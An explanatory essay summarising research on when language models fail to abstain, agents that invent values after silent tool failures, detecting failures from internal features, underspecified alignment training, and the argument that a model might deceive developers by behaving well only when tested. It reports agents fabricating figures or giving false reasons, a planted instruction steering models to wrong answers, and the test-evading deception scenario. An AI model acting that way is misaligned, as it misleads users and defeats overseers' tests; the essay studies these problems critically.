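Some questions leave out information that any model would need to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned.

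AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have a false premise, some have no known answer, and some concern events after the model's training. The researchers created others by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, which could mean declining to answer, expressing doubt or pointing out what was missing. Its judgements were correct for 88% of a sample that people had labelled.

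How often models abstained on unanswerable questions varied by question set, from nearly always on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost never on a set of medical questions. The 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 did about equally well.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. With more room to reason, one of them solved more problems but abstained no more often, and sometimes less.

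The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. In image networks, too, the features can distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones when the usual scores do not.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. A prompt describing when to abstain also helped both kinds of model, without causing many needless refusals. In one series of models, the early stages of post-training increased abstention on most types of question but reduced it on questions whose context lacked a needed detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained few such questions.

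A model learns to say "I don't know" from examples, as it learns any other output, and this behavior also has a limited domain. The model may reliably decline the kinds of question that developers trained it to decline, but confidently answer other kinds that are beyond it.

### Agents that fail without an error

An agent is a language model that uses other programs, called tools, to carry out a task. Its failures can be harder to notice than a wrong answer in a conversation, because people might not read every step.

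Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what an agent does when a tool returns nothing usable. They had the agent look up values such as a bank balance in fictional company systems and made every lookup fail. They call a reply dishonest if it presents a value without a warning or gives a false reason for withholding one. The table shows their results for 688 questions that the tools should have been able to answer, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

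| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| A mark saying "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable information | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An error message | 0% |

The 14.1% average depends on the mix of failures that the researchers planted, and six of their eight types came with a status of "ok". It also includes replies that repeat corrupted text as the answer, which a user would probably notice. The comparison with error messages is more informative, since the agent accurately reported failures when the tool returned an error message but sometimes invented a value when it had to infer the failure itself.

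The researchers then told the agent to begin each answer with a line stating whether the lookup had succeeded. This cut dishonest replies to 0.87%. Every lookup in the test failed, however, so that figure does not show how often the instruction would make an agent reject a good result. Most of the experiments also used only one model, and the judge was a related model whose labels the researchers checked on only 30 replies.

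Real tools can also fail without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial online services. One that searches for people at companies returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" but no results and no error for "vice_president". The same service accepted at least 18 terms for a person's department, but its description gave only one as an example. In all 88 attempts, twelve language models chose a department term that the service did not accept.

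The researchers let the agents continue to a final reply in 192 trials, of which 94 ended with no results. In 11 of the 94, the agent tried another term but never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94, the reply told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it gave an invented figure, though most replies included some caution. Nothing in the service's response showed that it had failed to understand the term, but it is implausible that no US company has any engineers, and a model with broad knowledge could treat that result as a warning. One model instead estimated from memory that there were five to seven million engineers.

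When Li, Guo and colleagues listed the accepted terms in a form that software can check, none of these failures occurred in 89 attempts. They had deliberately chosen fields with incomplete descriptions from three companies, so their results do not show how common the problem is. They are also affiliated with the company through which they accessed the services.

Neither study shows whether one could detect an ordinary failure from inside the model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested this on 660 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, with no planted failures. A run succeeded if the company's database ended in the correct state, which happened only 64 times. In most of the others the agent gave up, often politely offering to pass the customer to a person.

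Their detector records the network's features h, a list of d numbers, just before each step. It compares them with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the features in successful runs:

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d.

If every feature is two standard deviations from its mean, z is 2. z is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores the correlations between features. A run's score is its largest z.

The detector reached an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.716, so much of the signal may reflect only that failing runs tend to be longer. A language model asked to judge the runs called 99% of them failures, and its probabilities ranked them no better than chance. The hardest cases were 73 failures, drawn from two sets of runs, in which no tool had reported an error. On these, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.624, with a confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.720. If the scores for failures and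 successes followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 20% of these silent failures while flagging 10% of successes.

Some errors may leave no internal trace. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) gave small models an arithmetic problem with a planted instruction that led to the wrong answer, and looked for a disturbance in their features before they settled on that answer. Phi-3-mini showed a disturbance 57 tokens (words or parts of words) beforehand, but Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B showed none.

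This evidence is weak. The main example for Mistral-7B-Instruct is a single trial, and Phi-3-mini's warning appeared in only 17 of 50 runs with random sampling. Ruddell, who works for an AI safety company, has not published the formula for the measure. Another measure might have found a signal where this one stayed flat, and a model that follows a misleading instruction is not making an ordinary mistake.

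### What good behaviour in training leaves open

Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend, for example to be honest and stay within its instructions. They reward good behaviour in a range of situations, then test the model in similar ones. If several rules produce the same behaviour in those situations, the training is underspecified in the same way that training an image classifier can be.

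Suppose every tool failure in an agent's training comes with an error message. The rules "report every failure" and "report a failure if the response contains an error message" would then both earn full reward. More tests of failures with error messages could not distinguish the two rules, but an agent that had learned the narrower one would behave much like the agent that Sethi and colleagues tested. Their results don't prove that this was the cause, since failures without an error message are also harder to recognise.

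A model may also learn neither of the rules a developer has in mind. For example, most networks trained on the entries that two groups' multiplication tables share learned neither group's multiplication rule.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the choice of training material affects how far good behaviour carries over to different tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on stories of AIs behaving well, or on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), also helped.

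Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Underspecification would explain this, because a stress test can distinguish a broad rule from a narrow one only if developers don't train on similar cases. If they do, a model can pass by learning to behave well only in that kind of case. Explanations and advice may rule out more narrow rules, because they apply to situations that differ in many ways.

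This success does not seem typical. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some methods can therefore have broad effects, but developers cannot assume this from good results on familiar tests.

### The argument about deceptive models

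Some AI safety researchers extend the argument to models that deceive their developers. Suppose training gives a capable model an aim its developers did not intend. If the model can recognise when it is being trained or tested, and can work out that developers would change it if it behaved badly then, behaving well until deployment serves its aim. It would earn the same reward as a model with the intended aim. More tests would not distinguish the two, because the deceptive model would pass any test it recognised. Comparing several models might not help either, if all of them behaved well when tested.

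The weakest step in the argument is going from the claim that such a model could exist to the claim that training would produce it. Deception requires a stable aim, knowledge of the training process and the ability to plan around it, while a simpler rule could earn the same reward. Supporters can answer that nobody understands well which rules training tends to produce, and that more capable models meet the requirements for deception more easily. The uneven results of alignment training seem to fit a collection of narrow habits better than a single hidden aim, though they do not rule out a hidden aim.

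Critics can also point out that the model would have to recognise tests reliably, since one mistake could expose it. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests. They can also search the model's features, because a network that treats tests differently from real use must represent the difference somewhere. However, the work on detecting unfamiliar images shows how hard such a search can be without labelled examples, and nobody has a collection of the model's known deceptions.

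The silent failures of agents are not evidence of deception. An agent can invent a bank balance after a failed lookup without having a hidden aim, and a one-line instruction prevented most such replies. Tests in strange but obviously artificial situations could help to distinguish deception from narrow learning. Bad behaviour in these tests would suggest narrow learning, because a deceptive model would have reason to behave well. A model that behaved well in every test but badly in real use might be deceptive, but it might equally have learned a rule only from artificial situations.
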